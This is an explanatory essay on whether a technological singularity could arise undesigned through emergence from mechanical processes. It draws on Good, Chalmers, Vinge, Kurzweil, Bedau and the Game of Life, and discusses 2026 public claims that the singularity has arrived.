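# Emergent intelligence and the technological singularity: whether mechanical processes are enough

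## What is meant by a singularity, emergence and a mechanism

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which each generation of intelligent machines builds a more intelligent one, until machines far surpass human ability. Some people who expect a singularity also expect it to emerge, meaning that it would arise undesigned from the interaction of many simple parts, as the organisation of an ant colony does. Ordinary physical and computational processes may be enough to produce it, or these people may be relying, without noticing, on a cause that no mechanism supplies. Which is true depends largely on what "singularity", "emerge" and "mechanism" mean, and writers have used all three words loosely.

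### The singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the word "singularity" to a 1983 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The term had a forerunner in a conversation about accelerating technology between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, which Ulam described in 1958. The British statistician Irving John Good made the central argument before Vinge's article.

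Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In this argument, each machine is designed by a person or another machine. The argument involves emergence only if one adds the claim that the process could begin without a designer, as in Vinge's later suggestion that a large computer network might "wake up".

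Good saw little point in a machine of merely human intelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building one made no sense, because having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical, but thought that anyone who could build it could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. Good (1962) had already proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spending many times more to reach that of a human baby, and spending slightly more again to reach that of the baby Newton. The machine would then be taught its own construction and asked to design a larger and more economical one. Growth in this plan comes both from spending more on a bigger machine and from the machine's own better designs, but only the better designs produce an intelligence explosion.

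Chalmers set the argument out as premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that there will be superintelligence. Superintelligence here means a system whose abilities far exceed those of the most capable humans across most intellectual tasks. Chalmers's own standard is a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He adds the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. War, a ban on the research, or disinclination might stop them.

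The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is the weakest part of the argument, as Chalmers acknowledges. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation led to only a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

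Chalmers's argument for a singularity needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and the abilities people care about. It does not require intelligence to be a single thing, which some readers will doubt. He also defines intelligence, for this purpose, by what a system does. Whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious is then a separate question, and a machine without consciousness could still transform the world.

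People use "singularity" in at least three senses, which Chalmers separates. In the loose sense it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense it means Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The strict sense comes from adding a "speed explosion" to Good's argument. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The successor's two working years take one calendar year, the next machine's take six months, and the total is

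2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time infinitely many generations have come and gone. Chalmers does not expect this to happen, since physics as currently understood sets limits on speed and energy, but he thinks the limits probably lie far above human performance. From here on, "singularity" means the moderate sense.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found three features common to the serious accounts of the singularity: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity in history past which people cannot foresee events. Some of these accounts concern machines and others concern enhanced humans. An intelligence explosion in the moderate sense does not require such a discontinuity, since people might see it coming and follow part of its course.

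### Emergence

Emergence is the appearance in a whole system of properties or behaviour that its parts do not have individually. Gershenson (2022), in *Emergence in artificial life*, gives the example of a "Mexican wave", in which spectators in a stadium stand up and sit down, each shortly after a neighbour. The wave travels round the stands with a speed and a direction, though every spectator stays at the same seat.

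Gershenson admits that there is no agreed definition beyond that. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a survey running from physics to sociology, takes the novelty of the whole as the defining mark and leaves open whether unpredictability or self-organisation is also required. So broad a definition covers nearly everything. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that filing cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack. The breadth does little harm for the present question, because what matters is how the new property depends on the parts. It could do so in two very different ways.

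In weak emergence, the behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and their interactions, though working it out may be impractical. For example, a stadium wave is determined by where everyone sits and when each person stands. Philosophers have made the idea precise in several ways. Chalmers calls a property weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles governing the parts, but what is unexpected depends on the observer, and the definition above does not require surprise.

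Strong emergence means that nobody could deduce the facts about the whole, even in principle, from all the facts about its parts. Chalmers concludes that if anything is strongly emergent from physics, nature has fundamental laws beyond those of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the usual version of the view, in which the whole has causal powers that its physical basis lacks.

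Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that weak and strong emergence are the only forms that fit the cases philosophers care about, and that only the weak form is compatible with a purely physical world. Saying that intelligence "emerged" from a network or a swarm therefore doesn't settle whether mechanical processes were enough to produce it. They were enough if the emergence was weak, but something else contributed if it was strong.

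### Physical, mechanical, computable

Three claims about a process often travel together, and they come apart. A process is physical if nothing takes part in it except the matter, energy and fields that physics studies. It is mechanical if it consists entirely of parts interacting according to laws; this is close to Chalmers's account of a machine, under which he places every organ of the body, the brain included. And it is computable if an algorithm, a finite list of exact steps, could carry it out. (A computable process need not itself be computing anything. A falling raindrop does no sums, but a program can work out its path.)

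A process could be physical in this sense without being mechanical. For example, a world could contain only particles but have a special law that applies whenever enough of them form a certain pattern, and that does not follow from how they behave in smaller groups. The whole would then affect how its parts behave. Chalmers finds this idea coherent but knows of no compelling evidence for it, though he thinks quantum measurement, on some interpretations, is the most likely place to find some. Physicalism as philosophers usually state it excludes such a world, because it also holds that fundamental physics fixes everything that happens.

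The difference between mechanical and computable is harder to see, partly because logicians use "mechanical" as a technical word for "computable". *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against confusing the two. In the 1930s Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. He and Alonzo Church advanced the thesis that such a machine can carry out any method a person could follow by rote with pencil and paper. Because the thesis is only about what a person can do in this way, it does not limit what other machines, or brains, might do.

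The encyclopedia gives an example of a law-governed machine that solves a problem no algorithm can. An accelerating Turing machine takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over the second, a quarter over the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within two moments. No ordinary Turing machine can determine correctly, in every case, whether a given ordinary Turing machine will ever stop. To find out, the accelerating machine writes 0 on an answer square and imitates the given machine step by step. If the imitation stops, it goes back and changes the 0 to 1. After two moments the square holds the right answer. Each step follows a simple rule, and no outside cause interferes.

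Nobody has built one, and it depends on the same endless halving as the strict singularity, so the physical limits that Chalmers mentions count against it too. According to the encyclopedia entry, whether the universe allows some other process that is lawful but not computable is an open empirical question. The distinction between lawful and computable processes matters because several famous arguments against machine intelligence aim to show that no algorithm could do what the mind does. If one of them succeeded, the mind might still be a mechanism, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes it is. A digital computer could not then do what the mind does, but Chalmers observes that engineers could try to build artificial systems on the same non-algorithmic principle as the mind.

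### Causes that are not mechanisms

When people say that mechanism is not enough for intelligence, they have usually had one of three additions in mind.

The oldest proposed exception to mechanism is a nonphysical mind. René Descartes held that bodies are machines and that the human mind is a separate, immaterial substance. Such a mind would undermine a mechanical explanation of intelligent behaviour only if it acted on the brain and changed what a person does. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence that a nonphysical mind affects behaviour in this way. He adds that people might be able to imitate even a nonphysical process.

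Another candidate is intervention by a god or some other superior intelligence, for instance at a crucial point in evolution. The third is strong emergence, in which the whole gains a new power once its parts reach the right arrangement, and that power affects what the parts do. Because strong emergence needs neither a separate substance nor outside intervention, it is the easiest of the three to include unnoticed in a story about networks "waking up", especially as the word "emergence" also covers the uncontroversial kind.

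Intelligence may have needed enormous luck, or a history too long and complicated for anyone to repeat. Either would make it hard to reproduce, but its origin would be just as mechanical.

### Two questions

An emergent singularity is possible only if intelligence can arise mechanically from parts that lack it and can then undergo runaway growth. Different evidence bears on each condition.

Human evolution is a possible example of a mechanical process producing intelligence. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", without foresight, and that people ought therefore to be able to produce it too, and faster, because they can plan. An opponent has to identify a non-mechanical cause that contributed to evolution or explain why people cannot repeat what evolution did. But even if the human case shows how intelligence can originate, it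 does not show that runaway growth would follow. Brains have existed for a very long time without such growth, and Chalmers notes that biological reproduction is not obviously a method that anyone can improve to produce more intelligent children.

A miraculous origin would not rule out a runaway increase in intelligence either. Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people, and it does not depend on how that machine came about.

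### Neural networks and language models

Much of the recent evidence on both questions comes from artificial neural networks, which today's leading AI systems largely consist of. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn from experience, through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does.

A neural network is a large collection of simple units that each do a little arithmetic. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a unit with inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 calculates 1 − 0.6 and passes on 0.4, which becomes an input to other units. The weights and some similar adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. The largest networks have hundreds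 of billions of parameters or more.

The parameters start out more or less random, and the output is nonsense. Training is the automatic procedure that changes them. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and nudges each parameter in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times with more examples. The engineers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the parameters and usually cannot tell what one is for by looking at it.

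A language model is a neural network that has learned in this way to predict text. It takes in a passage and gives a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Any existing document shows which word came next, so training examples are plentiful. To produce text, a computer picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. After the model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcing the answers that people or automatic checks score highly, which is close to what Good had in mind.

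Neural networks are mechanical by construction, and computable when they run on a digital computer. They are also a natural place to look for weak emergence. Chalmers contrasted them with conventional business software, whose complicated behaviour comes from a complicated organisation that programmers put there. In a network, interesting behaviour comes from simple units combined in simple ways, which can feel like getting something for nothing. That is an exaggeration for large language models, because training puts a great deal of structure into their parameters, most of it from text that people wrote.

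## Claims that a singularity would emerge rather than be designed

Unlike Good, some writers have expected superhuman intelligence to appear without anyone designing it. Their claims can be checked only if they identify the parts, explain how the parts affect one another and state what would result.

### Vinge's four routes

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive. Researchers might develop a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. People might become so closely connected to computers that they would count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or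 after 2030.

Of the four routes to superhuman intelligence, only the network has to become intelligent without a designer. The other three are deliberate engineering, although the engineers may not be aiming at superhuman intelligence. Vinge observed that most people who build better interfaces do not recognise that they are amplifying intelligence.

The parts of the network are computers and the people using them, and they interact by exchanging information. Vinge noted that connections, bandwidth, archives and computer speed were all growing. He compared the internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's vision of the biosphere as a data processor, except that the internet would run a million times faster and contain millions of intelligent agents. Those agents are people, so this route does not start from parts that lack intelligence. Vinge also did not explain which exchanges of information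 would produce a mind, or why a growing network would develop one instead of just carrying more traffic.

He also expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined them protesting, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". The scene combines design with emergence, because the researchers built the model and are adjusting it on purpose but did not plan the ability that appears. This is a fair description of how people train neural networks today, except that an automatic procedure now adjusts the parameters.

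Vinge argues that nobody can prevent the singularity because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who forbids one ensures that a competitor gets it first. This is a different kind of emergence, in which rival governments and companies together produce a course of development that none of them chose. It is an ordinary social mechanism, and an agreement that the rivals could enforce on one another might stop it. The argument explains only why people would keep trying to build a superhuman machine and doesn't show that they would succeed.

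Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Or the philosophical arguments against machine minds might be right. In either case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it, and nothing would ever "wake up". So even in Vinge's account, the runaway depends on machines taking over design work.

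### The global brain

In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen of the Free University of Brussels tried to specify how a network could become intelligent. They started from an old comparison of society to an organism, with communication channels as its nerves. They thought the web already resembled a memory, because its links connected documents the way associations connect ideas. But the web could not learn, and it had become a labyrinth because people added links by their own judgement.

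Their remedy came from a theory of how brains learn, known as Hebb's rule, on which connections between things that are often active together grow stronger. Web links would likewise strengthen as people followed them. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, turned this into three bonuses. Suppose a reader goes from page A to page B and then to page C:

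- The links the reader followed, A to B and B to C, each gain 1.
- The shortcut from A to C gains 0.5, on the assumption that pages close together on a path are related.
- The return links, B to A and C to B, each gain 0.3, on the assumption that association runs both ways.

Each page displays its ten strongest links. A link that gains strength moves up the list, where more readers notice and follow it. Unpopular links keep their strength but drop down the list and eventually out of sight.

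Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of 150 common English nouns, linked at random. They ran the experiment twice for a few weeks in 1995, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*, and more than 600 volunteers took part each time. A volunteer started at a random noun, picked the most closely associated word from a list of ten, moved to that word's page and picked again, usually for about ten steps. At first the list for "mind" included "table", "party" and "wife". After volunteers had made 4,200 choices across the network, the list began with "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view".

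The second network sorted itself into nine groups of words, including one about time and one about movement. It started with different random links and different volunteers from the first, and it used the return bonus, which the first did not. Even so, the groups in the two networks overlapped by 76 per cent. Bollen and Heylighen considered two runs too few to show that such a network always settles into much the same form.

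In the first run, nearly every path ended in a single cluster of well-connected words. Few paths reached the words outside it, and those words learned little. The return bonus reduced this problem in the second run because strong links into the cluster now created weaker links out of it.

This is a clear case of weak emergence, because the rules organise the whole network using only information about pages one or two steps apart, and anyone with a record of the volunteers' choices could calculate the outcome. But the volunteers already knew that minds have thoughts. The network collected and arranged knowledge from intelligent parts, which is useful but well short of producing intelligence from unintelligent ones.

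Heylighen and Bollen proposed that, at a stage they called thinking, small programs would spread through the web along its strongest links. Suppose a dog keeps licking a mirror and its owner searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror". The programs would move on to "animal", "touching" and "glass", and might find a document about animals that like to touch glass, even if it contained none of the owner's words. At a later stage, the web would form new concepts and rules. It might find, for example, that most mirror-licking dogs in its documents had a certain nervous disease, and infer that the licking was a symptom. For that later stage, they could only list some techniques, such as statistical analysis and genetic algorithms, and they admitted that nobody had integrated them.

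Bollen and Heylighen did not expect intelligence to emerge from the web's growth alone. They complained that the web of their day "evolves, but does not adapt". It pursued no goals, could not correct its errors, and was expanding very fast without becoming better organised. Engineers would have to install the learning rules, and only the resulting organisation would be undesigned. If they are right, Vinge's network needs more than size and good connections to wake up.

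### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise the singularity with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He bases these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolutionary processes, including both life and technology, speed up because each stage provides better tools for producing the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In his account, when one technology approaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and overall growth continues.

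The parts in this account are inventors, companies and the tools they use. They interact by building on one another's work, which is supposed to produce exponential growth in computing power. People design each device without designing the overall trend. If the trend is real, it is weakly emergent, much as a market price is.

However, the feedback that Kurzweil describes does not guarantee exponential growth. Better tools speed up invention, but if each invention is also harder to find than the last, progress may slow down, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve with every generation. Whether the two effects balance has to be measured. Kurzweil's evidence is that growth has been exponential so far. This is a good reason to expect the trend to continue for a while, but it is weaker evidence that exponential growth is a law.

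The curve also shows only how much calculation people can afford, not how intelligent computers will be, and a fast computer still needs a suitable program. Kurzweil expected people to find such a program partly by studying how the brain works, so design would contribute a good deal to the intelligence itself.

### Musk's announcements

In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, told the podcast Moonshots that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 2026). He compared it to a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can return. His reason was that AI was growing exponentially because of improvements in algorithms, chips and data.

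Musk has a poor forecasting record. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, lists several of his failed forecasts, including one in 2024 that AI would match human abilities in general by 2025. That is a reason not to take his word for it, but his grounds are worth examining separately. They are compatible with a singularity in the loose sense of ever faster change. An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to make the improvements themselves, and the evidence for that was mixed. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that AI models were beginning to automate research, while people still chose the goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. None of this clearly involves emergence, since companies were deliberately working on the algorithms, chips and data.

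Musk came closer to a claim about emergence on 31 January, when he wrote that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network...*). Moltbook at least has parts, the agents, which interact through their posts. Musk did not explain what these interactions would lead to, and his next sentence was about how little of the Sun's power people use.

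The best evidence Musk has cited came in November, when the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. Two days after the announcement, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun is right that one spectacular ability does not amount to superintelligence, though driving is an odd example because it is only partly an intellectual task. The proof shows how capable AI has become in mathematics, but not that the ability arose without design or that each generation of AI is now building a better one.

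Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar announcement in July. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that nobody knows what the word means in these statements, and that Altman had written about the singularity a year earlier without defining it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. People on such a curve will always feel that they have reached the turning point, so the feeling is not evidence that they have.

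### Whether "emergence" explains anything

In *The Futility of Emergence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that he had very often heard people say intelligence is emergent, as if that explained it. He compared the word to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed was released in burning. If emergence means that large-scale behaviour comes from the interaction of smaller elements, it covers everything bigger than a quark. Someone who hears that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about minds, but may stop asking how they work.

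Yudkowsky objected to people offering the noun "emergence" in place of a model. He accepted the verb in statements such as that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, which physicists can model in detail. He proposed two tests for this misuse. The first is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. For example, "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing". The second is to replace the word with "magical" and see whether anyone would expect the world to behave differently.

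The computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) had made a similar complaint nearly twenty years earlier. He suggested that people like the idea of emergence because it lets them believe that the brain obeys physical causes while denying that anyone could explain thought in terms of its parts. For those who fear a mechanical account of the mind, he wrote, ignorance of the details provides "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul". In the terms used here, they are comforted by the strong sense of "emergence" even though they use the word in the weak sense.

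In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a writer calling himself DragonGod (2017) defended the word "emergent" by comparing it to "recursive", which programmers apply to a procedure that calls itself on smaller versions of a problem. Knowing that a sorting method is recursive is not enough to write it, but it helps a programmer know what kind of method to look for. Similarly, "consciousness is emergent" points to how neurons interact and implies that single neurons are not conscious to any degree. That could be false. If each member of a hive mind were conscious, the hive mind's consciousness would not be emergent in this sense.

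This reply works, but it achieves little. One reader pointed out that having a mass of more than a kilogram is then an emergent property of a brain, since no neuron weighs that much. DragonGod would exclude the example because neurons do have some mass. But that reasoning would also exclude Vinge's network, since its users already have some intelligence. Their combined intelligence might be more like a large mass than a new kind of property.

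Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought the point of the word "emergent" was to deny the need for a designer or central controller. For instance, the order in a bee colony comes from many bees responding to one another, not from the queen directing them, as people once believed. Calling the colony emergent rules out the old explanation, even if it does not supply the new one. I don't think calling it "magical" rules out either explanation, since the word could equally describe a colony that obeys its queen.

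In 2009, Yudkowsky answered such defences by saying that everyone who told him the word was useful gave it a different meaning. He thought people should state what they mean and leave the word out.

A comment on the online essay *The Reality of Emergence* distinguishes two claims people may be making when they call consciousness an emergent property of neurons. The modest claim is that at least one arrangement of a hundred billion neurons is conscious, which human brains show to be true. The bold claim is that most arrangements of that size would be conscious, so anyone who simulated enough randomly connected neurons would get a mind. Human brains are no evidence for the bold claim, because evolution and learning have arranged their neurons in very particular ways. The idea that a network will become conscious once it is big enough depends on something like the bold claim.

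### The claims without the word

Bollen and Heylighen's link rules easily pass Yudkowsky's test. They called their network "self-organising", but a reader can delete the term and still work out from the three bonuses which links will rank highest. The word "magical" could not take its place. Their plan for programs that spread along links also passes, because they described the steps. Their final stage, in which the web forms its own concepts, fails because they listed techniques without explaining how to combine them.

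Kurzweil's law passes in part. Without references to evolution or emergence, it still includes a mechanism, the use of better tools to make better tools, and leads to predictions that could turn out to be false. However, the mechanism does not determine the rate of growth or produce intelligence by itself. In his podcast statement, Musk does not appeal to emergence and describes only a trend in three inputs. His remark about Moltbook fails because he did not explain how the agents' exchanges would produce a singularity or what it would consist of.

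Vinge's claim that a network might "wake up" fails the test that Yudkowsky applies to "emergent", because a reader would expect exactly the same events if the phrase were replaced with "become intelligent by magic". His argument about competition passes. "Wake up" does imply that nobody need design the result, so it has some content on the bee-colony reading, but Vinge doesn't say what would produce the intelligence instead. His story about researchers adjusting parameters does somewhat better, because it describes a procedure and implies that abilities may appear abruptly and surprise the people who built the system, which experiments can check.

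A claim that fails the test may still be true, and its failure is not evidence that anything non-mechanistic is involved. Vinge did not specify a mechanism, nor did he suggest that a network would need a soul. His prediction is compatible with either an unknown learning process or a strongly emergent power.

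## Weak emergence: large-scale behaviour that follows from the parts

Vinge did not explain how a network could gain an ability that none of its computers had. Because the ability seems to come from nowhere, readers may suspect some further cause. The easiest way to check is to study a system with fully known rules.

### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a toy universe more than a game, since nobody plays it. It consists of an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Time moves in steps, and all the cells change together. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and on the eight cells around it:

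- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

Many patterns do nothing surprising. A single live cell dies at once. In a two-by-two block, each live cell has three live neighbours, so the block lasts forever. A row of three live cells turns into a column of three, because the end cells die and the dead cells directly above and below the middle one come to life. The column then turns back into a row in the same way.

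The glider also has only five live cells, but it does something more interesting (# is a live cell):

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the bottom left cell die because each has only one live neighbour. The other three survive, and two dead cells come to life because each has exactly three live neighbours. After three more steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right.

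The glider travels even though no cell moves and neither rule is about movement. Every four steps, it moves one place along the diagonal, unless something gets in its way. Someone could use this law to find where the glider will be after four million steps, by adding a million to its row and its column, without having heard of live cells, dead cells or neighbours.

The law follows from Conway's rules. The diagram shows the glider reappearing one place further on, and because the same rules apply everywhere on the grid, it must do so again. Unlike the rules, the law cannot be used to predict what happens when two gliders collide. They may destroy each other or produce a new glider, and to find out which, one has to apply the rules to each cell.

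Gliders can carry signals. Some larger patterns, called glider guns, fire gliders at regular intervals, and others, called eaters, destroy any glider that hits them. Conway proved that a suitable arrangement of such patterns works as a universal Turing machine, so a Life pattern can carry out any algorithm even though each cell only switches on or off.

A computer can be built in the Game of Life, but that doesn't mean computers tend to appear there. Most random starting patterns soon produce a glider, whereas Conway had to work out where to put the pieces of his computer. Simple parts may be able to form a very capable whole even though very few arrangements of them can do much. The modest and bold claims about conscious arrangements of neurons differ in the same way.

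### Properties that only simulation reveals

The R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells, differs from the glider in the position of just a few cells:

```
. # #
# # .
. # .
```

The pattern grows wildly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders, until it settles down after 1,103 steps. The debris it leaves fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern.

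In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences or chance events, but simulation is the only way to derive it. Simulating a system means working out what each part does next, given the parts around it, and repeating this step after step.

For comparison, Bedau describes a variant he calls Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes to life if any neighbour is live, and live cells never die. A single live cell grows into a square whose sides are 2,001 cells long after 1,000 steps, and we can work this out without simulating the steps. Spreading Life therefore has no weakly emergent properties in Bedau's sense. Nor does a glider on its own, since four steps are enough to predict its entire future. His definition is narrower than the one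 given earlier, under which a glider's motion does count as weakly emergent.

For Bedau, a property is weakly emergent only if no derivation shorter than simulation exists, regardless of human limitations. Even an ideal calculator, far faster than any computer and incapable of error, would have to simulate the R pentomino. If someone later found a shorter derivation, that would show the property had never been weakly emergent.

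This makes the definition objective but hard to apply, because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that there is none. There is a proof for one general question, whether a Life pattern will ever settle down. Since a Life pattern can act as a universal computer, Turing's result about whether programs stop applies to it. No algorithm can therefore answer the question for every starting pattern, even though the two rules fix the answer in each case.

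Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome without going through almost as many steps as the process itself. The orbit of an idealised planet is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position at any date without calculating its earlier positions. Wolfram contrasts this with patterns of cells that follow equally definite rules but for which no such formula seems possible. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, treats computational irreducibility and his own concept of weak emergence as the same thing.

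Even with perfect information, a forecaster would have to work through every step of an irreducible system to predict its behaviour. This differs from the better-known problem of chaos, where a tiny error in measuring the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless, as happens with the weather. Wolfram conjectures that almost all behaviour that looks complex is irreducible, even when the underlying rules are extremely simple, but proofs for particular systems are rare.

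Weak emergence can also produce behaviour that seems purposeful. Bedau describes experiments with Norman Packard's computer model, in which simple agents search for resources, reproduce and pass on genes that control how they react to their surroundings. A population with too little mutation keeps its existing habits, while one with too much loses good habits as fast as it acquires them. When the mutation rate was fixed, the population did best at the upper end of the rates that preserved order in the gene pool, somewhere between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

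The experimenters then gave each agent a gene for its own mutation rate. Over many generations, the rates fell into that same range, although the program did not set it as a target. At step 333,333, the experimenters scrambled all the genes for behaviour, so the population had to evolve useful behaviour again. Mutation rates rose sharply, then fell once the agents were finding resources efficiently. In a control run without natural selection on the mutation gene, the rates drifted.

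The model is modest but relevant evidence about the singularity. A process without foresight adjusted its own means of improvement, and this followed entirely from rules for individual agents. The process also settled at a useful rate rather than accelerating without limit.

### A whole that affects its parts

A whole can influence its parts, and people sometimes take this as a sign that something more than mechanism is at work. In one of Bedau's examples, a glider gun fires a glider every 46 steps. A cell in the line of fire comes to life as each glider arrives, stays live for four steps and is then dead for 42. The gun causes this rhythm, so a large pattern controls a single cell.

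But the gun consists of cells, and its influence on the distant cell consists of neighbours repeatedly affecting neighbours. Bedau therefore argues that the gun and its cells are not rival causes, just as an ocean wave and its water are not rival causes of a sandcastle's collapse. If the gun had a strongly emergent power, some cell would change in a way that did not follow from Conway's two rules.

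Calling the gun a cause is still informative. Suppose a messy, changing pattern happens to produce six evenly spaced gliders. The only explanation is the history of each cell involved. If a gun fires the six gliders, there is a further explanation, because the gun would have fired them even if many of its details had been different, and it will fire a seventh. Bedau compares the gun to a transit strike that jams the roads and makes everyone late for work. A list of which car blocked which would be accurate, but it would leave out the fact that everyone would have been late even if different cars had been on the road.

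This partly answers an objection to Bedau's definition. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* recounts the objection that if a property can be derived only by simulation, that is a fact about our knowledge, not about the world. Bedau accepts this for the accidental gliders, but he thinks the large-scale regularity in glider guns and traffic jams is a fact about the world, because it would hold however the small details turned out.

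### A shorter description

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that any claim of emergence requires, at a minimum, a coarse-graining that gives a shorter description which still predicts what the system does. To coarse-grain is to replace many small details with a few large-scale variables. For example, a complete description of water would give the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts how water flows using bulk quantities such as pressure. Engineers likewise build bridges without quantum mechanics. The change from one description to the other need not be sudden or surprising.

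In their view, people usually apply the term "emergence" when at least some of five conditions hold:

- **Scaling.** Adding more components of the same general kind leads to a new organisation that has a short description.
- **Criticality.** The system reorganises rapidly or abruptly as some condition changes, as water does when it boils, and the new organisation has a new description.
- **Compression.** The system contains a compressed representation of something and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
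- **Novel bases.** The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to represent a great many things, much as a printer produces thousands of colours from four inks.
- **Generalisation.** In a system that adapts, abilities that arose from one task also help with others.

Water can meet the first two conditions on the list, but the others make sense only for something that represents or learns, such as a brain. Krakauer and colleagues say that meeting one condition may be enough, so two systems could both count as emergent but have little in common beyond each having a short description.

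Bedau and Wolfram look for behaviour that no shortcut can predict, whereas Krakauer and colleagues look for behaviour that one can. A lone glider follows a short law, which is a good reason to call it emergent on their complexity-science account but disqualifies it on Bedau's.

The two tests can concern different facts about one system, so they do not contradict each other. In another of Bedau's variants, 3-3 Life, a cell is live at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are live now. Every starting pattern he describes quickly shrinks to a few small shapes that stay still or blink. This shrinking is a reliable large-scale law, but the only way to find out exactly which shapes will remain is to run the pattern.

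In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied this combination systematically. They used the simplest cellular automata, which have a single row of cells. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule specifies the next state for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered.

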